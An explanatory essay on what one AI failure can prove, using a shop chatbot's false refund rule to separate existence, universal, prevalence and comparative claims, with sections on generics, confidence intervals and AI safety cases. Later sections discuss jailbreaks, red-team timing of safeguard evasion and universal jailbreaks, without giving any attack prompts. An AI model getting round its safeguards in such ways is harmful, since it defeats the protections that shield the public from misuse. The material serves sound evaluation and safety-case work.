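# What a Single AI Failure Can Prove: Existence Claims and Prevalence Claims

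## What different claims can one AI failure be used to support?

Much of the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) systems starts from single documented cases of false, harmful or unwanted output. People draw conclusions from these cases about the system, the company behind it or AI in general, and the conclusions differ in the evidence they need. An *existence claim* holds that something has happened or can happen at least once under stated conditions. A *universal claim* holds that something always or never happens. A *prevalence claim* concerns how often something happens in a defined set of cases, and a *comparative claim* holds that it happens more often in one group, system or condition than in another. A single failure can prove an existence claim and can refute a universal one, but prevalence and comparative claims also need counts of other cases.

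Suppose an online clothes shop accepts returns of sale items for 14 days and runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions. One Tuesday a customer asks how long she has to return a coat she bought in the sale, and the bot tells her 60 days. She saves the conversation, the shop finds the same exchange in its log, and nobody disputes what the bot wrote or that it was wrong. People might now make these six claims about the bot.

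| Claim | Logical form | What one verified failure does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The bot can state a false refund rule. | Existence claim | Proves it |
| The bot never states a false refund rule. | Universal claim | Refutes it |
| The bot states a false refund rule in more than 5% of chats. | Prevalence claim with a figure | Leaves it open |
| The bot states false refund rules more often to customers who write in Spanish than to those who write in English. | Comparative claim | Leaves it open |
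| The bot usually gets refunds wrong. | Prevalence claim, with "usually" standing for more than half of cases | Leaves it open |
| The bot cannot handle refunds. | Unclear: either universal ("it never gets one right") or prevalence ("it fails too often for the job") | Leaves it open on both readings |

The last claim causes the most trouble because it sounds like a direct report of what happened. "Cannot handle refunds" could mean that the bot never gets a refund question right. The coat conversation is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, and one correct answer would refute it. The claim could also mean that the bot fails too often to be trusted with the job, which can only be judged by finding out how often it fails and deciding how many failures the job allows. Claims that a language model does not understand what it writes are ambiguous in a similar way.

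The failure rules out an error rate of exactly zero, and it gives a shop that had thought such errors impossible a reason to look for more. But the conversation is compatible with one false answer in two and with one in a hundred thousand, so the log entry can't show that the bot usually gets refunds wrong, and the shop can't use it to show that the bot usually gets them right.

### Why one case refutes "never"

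A single conversation in which the bot states a false refund rule refutes the claim that it never does so, but a year of correct answers could not have proved that claim. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper traced this asymmetry to the logical form of universal statements, which are "never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements". He gave the example that seeing any number of white swans does not justify concluding that all swans are white.

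The chatbot stated a false refund rule on Tuesday, so the claim that it never states one is false. This follows deductively, so anyone who accepts the log must accept the conclusion. Correct answers in the first 10,000 chats, however, do not logically guarantee a correct answer in chat 10,001. A long run of correct answers can still support the claim that failures are uncommon, which is a prevalence claim.

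By contrast, one case proves an existence claim, and no number of failed searches disproves it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with unicorns. Failing to find one in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Likewise, a tester who asks the bot 500 refund questions and gets 500 correct answers has not shown that it can't state a false rule, since the customer's question about the coat may have been the 501st. "The bot can state a false refund rule" is the denial of "the bot never could", so proving one refutes the other. This is why a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should refuse) needs to work only once to disprove a promise that the safeguards always hold.

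In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) required a reproducible effect before he would count a theory as falsified, and he gave little weight to a few stray observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* separates the logic of falsification, in which one genuine counter-instance is enough, from the method, in which observers make mistakes and instruments give wrong readings.

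Popper's demand for reproduction applies less strongly to a chatbot. He had laws of nature in mind, where a stray result is more likely to be a measurement error than an exception to the law. In the refund case, the customer and the shop agree on what the bot wrote, so the claim that it never makes this mistake is false even if the mistake happens only once. Reproduction matters more when the only evidence is a screenshot that someone could have edited, or when the shop wants to know whether the fault is still there. Even then, the shop learns little from one repeat, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly on the second attempt and wrongly on the ninth.

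### "It can happen" under which conditions?

Popper called the reports that can contradict a universal claim "basic statements". He gave them a fixed form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy renders as "There is an X at Y". The "at Y" can easily drop out when a failure becomes a news item. For example, "The bot can state a false refund rule" is short for the claim that a particular version of a language model produced this sentence in reply to a particular conversation, while running with the shop's instructions, whatever copy of the returns policy it had that day, and a certain setting for randomness. The input includes everything the customer had typed before the question, since earlier messages affect later answers.

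Suppose the shop switches to a new version of the model on Friday. The claim about Tuesday's system remains true. It is a separate existence claim that Friday's system can make the same mistake, and the old conversation does not prove it. The conversation does give a reason to test the new system, often a strong one, since successive versions may share training data and weaknesses. The same is true if another shop uses the same model with different instructions, or if a tester reaches the model directly without the shop's instructions.

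A defender can also use conditions to protect a claim from a counterexample. After Tuesday, the shop might say that its bot never misstates the rules *when customers ask clearly*, and that the question about the coat was not clear. Popper granted that logic always lets a defender rescue a universal claim by changing a definition or adding an assumption after the fact. He therefore proposed a rule of method that allows useful changes of definition, provided people treat the result as a new theory and examine it afresh. Under this rule, the shop must say in advance what counts as a clear question and then test the bot on clear questions. If a "clear" question just means one the bot answered correctly, no conversation could contradict the claim, and the claim gives customers no information.

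### How often, and out of what?

To support the claim that the bot states a false rule in more than 5% of chats, we need a *population of cases* and a *denominator*, which the coat conversation does not supply. The population is the full set of uses, prompts or people that the rate is meant to describe. The denominator is the number of cases in which the failure could have occurred, and we divide the number of failures by it to get the rate.

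Suppose the bot handled 10,000 chats in March, of which 1,000 concerned refunds, including 50 about returning sale items. Staff read every chat and found five in which the bot gave a false refund rule, all about sale items. The bot therefore gave a false refund rule in 0.05% of all its chats, 0.5% of its refund chats and 10% of its chats about returning sale items. All three figures are correct and rest on the same five failures. A claim of "more than 5%" is true only of the last group. Someone deciding whether to keep the bot on the website might care most about refund chats as a whole, while a customer who has just bought a coat in the sale should care about the 10%.

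The denominator and the population can differ in size. If staff read a random 200 of the 1,000 refund chats, the denominator is 200, but the population they want to know about is still all 1,000, and perhaps next month's refund chats too. If they read only the chats that led to complaints, they can calculate a failure rate for those chats but learn little about refund chats in general. They can learn even less about the general rate from the coat conversation, which became public because the answer was wrong. Customers do not usually save and share correct statements of the returns policy, so a failure that becomes public in this way provides a numerator of one and no denominator.

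A comparative claim needs a failure rate for each side of the comparison. Complaints that a system is biased are usually claims of this kind. If the customer with the coat wrote in Spanish, her case shows that the bot can mislead someone who writes in Spanish, but not whether it misleads English writers less often, equally often or more often. Counting the failures in each group is not enough either. With four failures among Spanish writers and eight among English writers, Spanish writers could still have the higher failure rate if far fewer of them use the bot.

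### Sentences that hide the difference

People who hear about the coat are more likely to say "that bot gets refunds wrong" or "chatbots make up refund rules" than to repeat a claim from the table word for word. Linguists call such sentences *generics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that a generic does not specify how many members of a kind have the property. One can answer the question "How many ravens are black?" with "all" or "most", but not with "ravens are black".

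The sentence "chatbots make up refund rules" doesn't imply any fixed rate. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than 90% of humans are. Someone who says that chatbots make up refund rules may therefore have one case in mind or thousands, and the listener can't tell which from the grammar.

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman studied how people interpret generic sentences, and when they accept them as true, in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications* (2010). *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes the first experiment. The researchers invented animals so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers"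 and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. The other group learned the percentage first (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and then judged whether the generic was true. The first group's estimates averaged about 95%. In the second group, the percentages at which people accepted the generic averaged about 70%, and some people accepted it at only 10% or 30%. When the sentence included "most", the two averages were about equal.

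If this carries over to AI failures, someone who knows of a modest number of false refund rules can say the generic "chatbots make up refund rules" and leave the listener believing that nearly all chatbots do. Cella and colleagues tested whether the effect extends beyond animals, in four studies with 665 people, and found a gap of equal size for sentences about invented groups of people. These experiments didn't include sentences about software, so applying the result to chatbots is an inference, but an effect that holds for both animals and people probably extends to other subjects.

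The size of the gap is in dispute. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, objected that the 2010 study scored acceptance by averaging all the levels at which a participant said "true", rather than finding the lowest level the participant would accept. A person who said "true" at every level from 10% to 90% would score 50. Reuter and colleagues asked people directly for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true. They found no statistically significant gap for plain generics like "Lorches have red feathers", but they did find one for generics about dangerous properties, such as "deadly red feathers". They also found gaps for sentences with "some", "most", "usually" and "typically", of around 10 percentage points for plain properties.

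The finding about listeners is better supported than the finding about speakers. In both sets of experiments, people inferred a high percentage from a generic, higher than from a sentence with "most". But how much evidence people need before they assert a generic depends on how the researcher asks. The 2010 study also found that people accept generics about dangerous or distinctive properties more readily than neutral ones, which would matter here because AI failures make the news when they are striking. Reuter and colleagues did not find this trend. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found that danger makes people more willing to endorse a generic, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the effect.

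The result for "some" means that a writer can avoid generics and still mislead readers. Reuter and colleagues imagine a company that advertises "some of our cereal boxes have a toy" when 2 boxes in 100,000 do. The sentence is true, but parents would have good reason to feel misled. In the experiments in *Generics and Quantified Generalizations*, speakers in neutral or cooperative situations mostly chose sentences whose implied rate was close to the real one. In uncooperative situations, many chose a sentence that was true but likely to mislead. Both sides of an argument about a chatbot can do this. A critic who writes "some customers get false refund rules" and a shop that writes "mistakes are possible" could be relying on the same log entry, but they would give readers quite different impressions of the failure rate.

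## When does one failure settle the question?

One failure is enough when the disputed claim is universal or concerns only that case. The coat conversation, for example, refuted a claim of "never". Likewise, a single bypass refutes an AI developer's guarantee that nobody can bypass a *safeguard*, a measure meant to stop an AI system from producing or doing something prohibited.

A single failure is enough to breach an absolute prohibition, but it doesn't make the rule false, as it would a guarantee. If a shop forbids its bot to give one customer's address to another, and the bot does so once, the rule stays in force and the shop has to answer for the breach. The number of breaches may affect the size of a fine or the urgency of a repair. Some rules that sound absolute actually set a tolerance, though. If the shop's contract with the bot's supplier allows one wrong answer in 1,000, a single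 wrong answer doesn't breach it, and anyone who alleges a breach has to show that the error rate is higher than that.

A claim that a particular person suffered harm doesn't depend on a rate either. Suppose the customer believes the bot, brings the coat back on day 30, and the shop refuses to refund her. She says the bot's answer cost her the price of a coat. The shop can't rebut this by showing that 99.9% of customers got the right answer. But she does have to show that the false answer caused her loss. If the shop would have refused the coat on any day because she had worn it to a party, the bot's answer didn't cause the loss.

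### One success can prove an ability

A single success can prove that a system is able to do something. In November 2026, an internal research model at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, solved the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space in a regular way and stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, every such operator maps at least one line into itself. The question was whether every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense, has a closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, that it maps into itself. The model showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

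The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) that the model found the proof on 14 November, and that Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, worked with Claude on the wording, and posted a five-page paper on 2 December.

One operator was enough to refute the claim that every operator has such a subspace. One proof was also enough to show that the model can produce a proof of this kind. But we can't tell from one proof how many other open problems the model has tried and failed to solve, so we can't calculate its success rate. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a month working with the model on her own problem would want to know that rate.

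As with failures, the claim holds for the conditions under which the success occurred. On 5 November, while working on the proof, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result of the previous month, which dealt with a related but more modest problem. The model can therefore find the proof when it has that construction, but we don't know whether it could have found it without the construction. Sometimes the conditions include a person. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps that dates from 1939, by finding a single map that violates it. Their success proves what the two could do together, but we would need a record of who contributed what to say what Fable 5 could do alone.

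One success also proves little if luck or copying could explain it. A bot that correctly answers one yes-or-no question about refunds may have guessed. A correct five-page proof of an open problem is stronger evidence, because nobody produces one by chance and there is no published solution to copy. One failure doesn't prove that a system lacks an ability, since a system that is able to do something may still fail on a given occasion.

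### What to check before one case counts

When a conclusion rests on one case, a mistake about that case leaves the conclusion unsupported. Anyone relying on the case should first check that the record is authentic, that the output came from the named system, and that the output meets the definition of the failure.

An unedited screenshot can still leave out what came before. If the customer had first asked the bot to play a shop with a 60-day policy, its reply about the coat would be real but would not misstate the shop's actual policy. Checking authenticity therefore requires the whole conversation, ideally from two parties with opposite interests, as in the coat case.

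An employee may also have typed "60 days", since some shops' chat windows pass difficult questions to staff. Even if the bot wrote it, the error may have come from the shop's own instructions rather than the underlying language model. The same log entry can therefore prove that the shop's bot failed but be only weak evidence of a fault in the developer's model.

Whether an output counts as a failure is often harder to decide. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss this for *red teaming*, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. They note that testers often use red teaming as an "existence proof", to find examples of unwanted behaviour without measuring how common it is. They distinguish the true criterion for failure, such as what a company's policy prohibits, from the judge that applies it, which may be a person,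 a text-matching rule or another AI model.

Judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which automated judges often marked a safe response by Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful. In another, the judge counted replies containing only a technical marker as successful attacks. The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had classed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that answered one of those two would have failed the test without doing anything wrong.

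These errors matter especially when people pick a single case out of many. Suppose a system never misbehaves, and an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge will flag about 100. A critic who publishes the most striking of them will be reporting a failure that never happened. To catch the mistake, someone only needs to check that one reply against the written rule.

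Successes need the same scrutiny. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in January 2013 that every operator on a Hilbert space *does* have an invariant subspace. A gap came to light within days, and they withdrew the paper. Anthropic released its proof with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. This rules out gaps like the one in the 2013 proof, but the checking program may still have a bug, or the theorem it checked may differ from the one people care about.

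Both concerns are realistic. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that led Lean to accept a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose real proof is enormous. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Go Check Yourself rebuilt Claude's proof in version 4.34.1, which includes the fix, and three separate checkers accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

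The site's reviewers also compared the formal statement with the original problem. They confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces and not the wider class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. They then deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and confirmed that the proof no longer worked. Someone checking an AI failure can run a similar test by giving the judge a reply known to be harmless and seeing whether the judge flags it.

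### What doctors accept from a single report

Doctors usually rank reports about single patients among the weakest evidence, because a patient who falls ill after taking a drug might have fallen ill anyway. But Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argued that for certain adverse reactions, one well-documented case proves that the drug caused or contributed to the harm, and no formal study needs to confirm it.

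Investigators traditionally look at timing, asking whether the symptoms began after the patient took the drug, eased when she stopped, and came back when she took it again. Aronson and Hauben looked for physical evidence that ties the drug to the injury, which they compared to evidence at a crime scene. The table lists their four kinds of evidence, with a possible counterpart for each in the case of the shop's bot.

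| What the doctor finds | Medical example | Crime-scene comparison | Counterpart for the shop's bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The injury contains the drug, or a substance the body made from it | Urinary stones made of the drug | Culprit caught at the scene | A leaflet repeats the false rule in the exact words of the bot's logged reply |
| The injury has a location or pattern specific to the drug | Tissue damage where a chemotherapy drug leaked from a vein | Culprit seen committing the crime | The false rule appears in a window where only the bot can write |
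| A physical or chemical test demonstrates the reaction | Skin reacts to the drug under ultraviolet light, but not in comparison tests | Investigators recreate the crime | The same version of the bot repeats the error with one policy file and not with another |
| The microbe in the patient matches the one in the product | Infection from a live vaccine | Culprit's DNA at the scene | The false rule matches an outdated page in the bot's files |

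Aronson and Hauben warn that the drug is sometimes an "innocent bystander". A urinary stone made mostly of triamterene, a drug that increases urine output, counts as definitive evidence, but one with only a little triamterene does not, since it may have formed for another reason and then absorbed the drug. Matching text works well as similar evidence about AI, because logs preserve exact words, but the same warning applies. Suppose a lawyer uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a brief, then files it with a citation to an invented court case. The chatbot's wording appears throughout the brief, but the invented case may have been in the lawyer's draft. To blame the chatbot, we need a log in which the case first appears in the chatbot's reply.

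An error's location is good evidence of which system made it when only that system can write there. The pattern of an error is much weaker evidence in software than in medicine, because people also invent sources and misremember rules, and two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. A false paragraph may "sound like" a certain chatbot, but that resemblance is far weaker evidence of its source than a burn around an injection site is that the injection caused it.

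Recreating the event is easier with software. Doctors can do it only when the test is ethical, but the shop can run a copy of its bot 500 times with the outdated policy page and 500 times without it, and no customer is affected. The shop needs the same version of the model, though, and the developer may have withdrawn it. Aronson and Hauben also note that the skin test can miss real reactions. Rerunning a chatbot can also miss a real error, because its answers vary.

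Doctors usually know what the injury is but struggle to show that the drug caused it. With a chatbot, the log is often enough to establish who produced the sentence, and the difficulty is showing that the sentence caused a loss. None of the four kinds of evidence helps the customer with that. She needs evidence about herself, such as a message telling a friend that she'll return the coat next month because the shop allows 60 days.

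Aronson and Hauben drew up their categories from experience and then searched the literature for examples, so their list is a reasoned proposal. They did not test how often such reports turn out to be right. *Case Reports as Evidence in Pharmacovigilance* (2014) also accepts their central idea, that a single anecdote can sometimes prove that a drug caused an adverse event. For Aronson and Hauben, that proof applies only to the person affected, and researchers still need independent data to work out the size of the risk to others.

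### What a counterexample does to a safety case

Some AI developers and researchers now use a *safety case* to explain why they think a system is safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines this, following a British defence standard, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. More specific claims support the main claim, and test results and other evidence support those. Some of the supporting claims are universal, so a single counterexample would disprove them.

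*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up example about cyberattacks. The developer claims that, when a new type of attack appears, it will detect the attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This claim rests on three others: that monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, that staff revise the safety case within five days, and that the developer shuts the system down within one more day.

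Suppose monitoring once takes three days to detect a new type of attack. This case refutes the claim that monitoring detects every new type within one day. It does not refute the seven-day claim, because staff might have revised the safety case in two days and shut the system down on the sixth. But the developer no longer has a sound argument for the seven-day claim, because that argument relied on detection within one day. A counterexample to a premise removes support for the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

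Safety engineers call a doubt about any part of the argument a *defeater*. A defeater may contradict a claim, or it may cast doubt on the quality of the evidence or on the step from the evidence to the claim. In the example, a successful shutdown drill supports the last claim, but evidence that staff would ignore the procedure under pressure casts doubt on what the drill proves. One jailbreak can both contradict the claim that the safeguard blocks every prohibited request and cast doubt on earlier tests that found no way around it.

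The developer then investigates and may be able to refute the defeater, for instance by showing that the alleged jailbreak produced nothing prohibited. If the defeater stands, the developer has to change the system or the argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why reviewers accepted or dismissed each defeater and what they assumed. The record matters most for dismissals, since a developer has an interest in deciding that an embarrassing case doesn't count.

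Repairing the safeguard fixes the bypass that someone found, but it does not show that no others exist. The developer can instead make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of harm above a stated amount is at most some percentage. The second claim promises less safety, but the developer may be able to argue for it with more confidence.

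Even then, high confidence is difficult to reach, because doubts about each part of an argument add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyberattack argument with seven components, all necessary and independent. They calculated that 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

### From "impossible" to "costly"

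Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give a detailed example of a weaker claim in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They claim that, with the safeguards in place, the assistant does not raise the risk of such harm above a set threshold. They do not claim that nobody can bypass the safeguards. They argue mainly that a bypass takes more time than most would-be attackers will spend. They consider attackers who are novices, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

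To estimate how long it takes to evade an assistant's safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone would ask in order to cause harm. The developer then pays a red team to get the assistant to fulfil them, and records how many requests each member gets fulfilled and how long it takes. If the developer would have banned a member's account, it adds the time needed to get a new one. It then plots a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

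A mathematical model turns this curve into an estimate of risk:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*a* is the expected number of attempts, and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success, where *p*(*t*) is the chance for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Safeguards lower the risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and makes ten requests a day. An unprotected assistant would supply them in 20 days. If evading the safeguards for all 200 adds 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. If most attackers give up after a month, few will last 80 days.

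A red-team member who gets one request through after three days of work has refuted the claim that "this safeguard cannot be bypassed", but this doesn't weaken the safety case, which already counts that success as a point on the curve. A *universal jailbreak* is far more serious. Clymer and colleagues define it as an easy, repeatable way to change any question so that the assistant answers as if it had no safeguards. If someone published one, the extra 60 days could shrink to almost nothing for everybody.

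Clymer and colleagues therefore simulated a deployment in which all the safeguards suddenly fail in this way. Risk began to rise at once, but with their example settings it took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. The safety case commits the developer to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within one month, two months before risk would cross the threshold. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, so these periods are not reliable estimates for a real system.

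The weaker safety case still has universal premises that one event could refute, such as the premise that the developer will always correct the deployment within a month of learning that risk is rising towards the threshold. A single correction that takes six weeks would make that premise false. People who report a jailbreak to a developer that relies on such an argument should therefore say how long the jailbreak took to find and how many kinds of request it works on, and then track how long it keeps working.

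Weakening a claim from "impossible" to "costly" can also be a way to avoid being proved wrong, like the shop's appeal to customers who "ask clearly". The developer can prevent this by saying in advance which attackers it means and how much effort they will spend. Clymer and colleagues' version does so by defining the novice, setting a threshold and committing to a deadline.

The argument also depends on the type of harm. It works best when an attacker needs many answers over weeks or months, because the safeguards then repeatedly delay the attacker and the developer has time to respond. If a handful of answers is enough, or the attacker can act within days, the first successful bypass may lead to harm before anyone fixes the flaw. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open question.

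## What does one failure say about how often a system fails?

One failure reveals little about how often a system fails unless we know how many times people have used it. A chatbot with enough users will eventually make a mistake that someone can screenshot, whether it fails once in ten uses or once in a million.

Suppose a bot has the same probability *p* of failing on every use, and that the uses are independent, so a failure on one doesn't change the chance of failure on another. The bot gets through one use without failing with probability 1 − *p*, two uses with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *N* uses with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Otherwise it fails at least once, so:

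chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 uses | In 10,000 uses | In 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.997% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A bot that fails once in ten uses on average will almost certainly fail at least once in a million uses, but a bot that fails once in a million uses on average also has a 63% chance of doing so. Learning that a bot has failed at least once in a million uses therefore barely helps us tell which of the two it is. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%. If the bot had been used only once and failed, the evidence would be much stronger, because that result is 100,000 times more likely at the higher rate.

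A system that fails once in a million uses, and is used a million times a day, averages one failure a day. If the uses are independent, about 37% of days pass without a failure, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more, so the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) multiply the failure rate by the number of daily queries for such a model and treat the answer, 1, as the chance of at least one harmful output, when it is the average number per day.

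Real uses differ in risk and are not fully independent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) handles unequal risks by giving each query its own failure probability and multiplying the chances that each one does not fail. Shared causes are harder to handle. Suppose a bot answers a million questions a day and makes no mistakes on 99 days out of 100, but on the hundredth an outdated policy page causes 100 false answers. Its average failure rate is still one in a million, but the chance of a failure on any given day is 1%, rather than the 63% it would be if failures were independent.

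### When we know the number of trials

If we know how many cases someone tested, we can calculate a *confidence interval*, a range of failure rates compatible with the data. The method used for a 95% interval gives a range containing the true rate in 95% of samples. In the "exact" method, the lower end is the failure rate at which a tester would see this many failures or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which she would see this many or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

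| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1 trial | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 failure in 20 trials | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 5 failures in 1,000 trials | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.2% |

Suppose the shop picks one refund question at random from its logs, asks the bot, and gets a wrong answer. The 95% confidence interval for the bot's error rate then runs from 2.5%, the rate at which a wrong answer would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, up to 100%. The shop has some evidence that errors are not extremely rare, but they could still be the exception or the norm. If the shop instead asked 20 randomly chosen questions and got one wrong answer, the interval would run from about one error in 800 questions to about one in four.

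The interval that starts at 2.5% applies only if someone decides to run a single trial and would report the result either way, so we can't use it for the coat conversation.

Researchers who publish error bars for AI tests mostly use a simpler formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that this formula is unreliable on small tests. For one failure in 20, it gives a range from −5% to 15%, although a failure rate can't be negative. For one failure in one trial, it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in their simulations. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson score interval, which runs from 0.9% to 24%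 for one failure in 20. Its lower end is noticeably higher than the exact interval's, but the shop still can't rule out an error rate of one in five.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The simpler formula also gives a range of zero width when a test finds no failures, as if the tester had proved that the failure never happens. Surgeons can be tempted to conclude the same about deaths after a series of operations without one. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of what is now called the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*.

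The rule follows from the probability of *n* uses in a row without a failure, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* when the failure rate is *p*. Setting this probability to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The whole 5% goes to the upper end of the interval because the lower end is zero.

A tester who asks the bot 500 randomly chosen refund questions and gets 500 correct answers can say that the error rate is probably no higher than 0.6%, which still allows six false answers in every 1,000 refund chats. To show in the same way that the rate is probably below one in a million, she would need three million correct answers with no errors.

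Drug regulators use the rule for side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. Doctors and patients choose whether to report a side effect, so the number of reports is a poor guide to its frequency. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against calculating frequencies from such reports. It recommends going back to the trials, in which nobody had the side effect, and dividing three by the number of patients to get an upper limit. The shop could do the same with its 500 test questions after the coat complaint, as long as they included enough questions about sale items. When a trial is small, the limit can be far above the true rate. A drug tested on only 100 patients gets an upper limit of 3% for a side effect that may affect one patient in 100,000.

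### When a few failures refute a claimed rate

A few failures can refute a claim about a rate if the tester chooses the cases at random. Suppose the shop's contract allows the bot one wrong answer in 1,000, and staff test it with 20 randomly chosen refund questions. If the bot meets the limit, they have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer and about a 0.02% chance of seeing at least two. Two wrong answers would therefore be strong evidence that the supplier has broken the contract.

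The same result means less if we only hear about the tests that went badly. Suppose 50 shops each put 20 questions to bots that all meet the limit. Across those 1,000 questions, there is a 63% chance that at least one shop sees a wrong answer, and that shop is the most likely to complain.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, used a calculation of this kind in *Tests of Awkward Questions* (2023) to challenge a claim about GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. He wrote six short stories and asked the model whether each contained an awkward question. He intended none of them to, though he accepted that people might disagree. The model answered yes for five of the six. According to Davis, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had claimed that the model made this mistake at a rate of only 0.2. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023),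 Kosinski had reported that the same version of GPT-3 solved 90% of a set of tasks about what other people believe.

If the error rate were 0.2, as claimed, and the stories were independent, the chance of exactly five mistakes in six would be 6 × 0.2^5 × 0.8, or 0.001536, and the chance of six would be 0.2^6, or 0.000064. The chance of at least five mistakes would therefore be 0.0016, about one in 600. Davis had posted one of the five misjudged stories earlier and reran it after correcting a typo, so he may have known in advance that the model would get it wrong. Without that story, there are four mistakes in five, and the chance of at least four at the claimed rate is about 0.007, so bad luck is still an unlikely explanation.

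Davis wrote, "Presumably, there is a systematic difference between his examples and mine." He did not conclude that Kosinski's figure was wrong. The calculation assumes that both men drew their stories from the same population, but Davis wrote his own. He also noticed that in the one story the model judged correctly, the character doesn't ask a question. If the model tended to call any question awkward, its error rate would depend on how many of the harmless stories contained one, and two honest testers could get very different results. Davis's six stories refute the claim that the model errs on only 20% of harmless stories no matter who writes them. To find out whether the 0.2 was right for Kosinski's kind of story, someone would have to draw new stories from the source Kosinski used.

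### Two different failure rates

A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random has two failure rates that people often confuse. One is the share of prompts on which it fails when a tester tries each prompt once. The other is how often it fails when a tester repeats the same prompt, which Jones and colleagues call the prompt's *elicitation probability*.

Imagine a shop has two bots that each receive the same 100 refund questions. Bot A always gets the question about sale items wrong and the other 99 right. Bot B has a 1% chance of getting each question wrong. A tester who asks each question once should expect one error from either bot. If she then repeats the question that failed, Bot A will fail every time, while Bot B will fail about 1% of the time. The shop may be able to fix Bot A by correcting one page of its policy, but Bot B's errors aren't tied to any one question.

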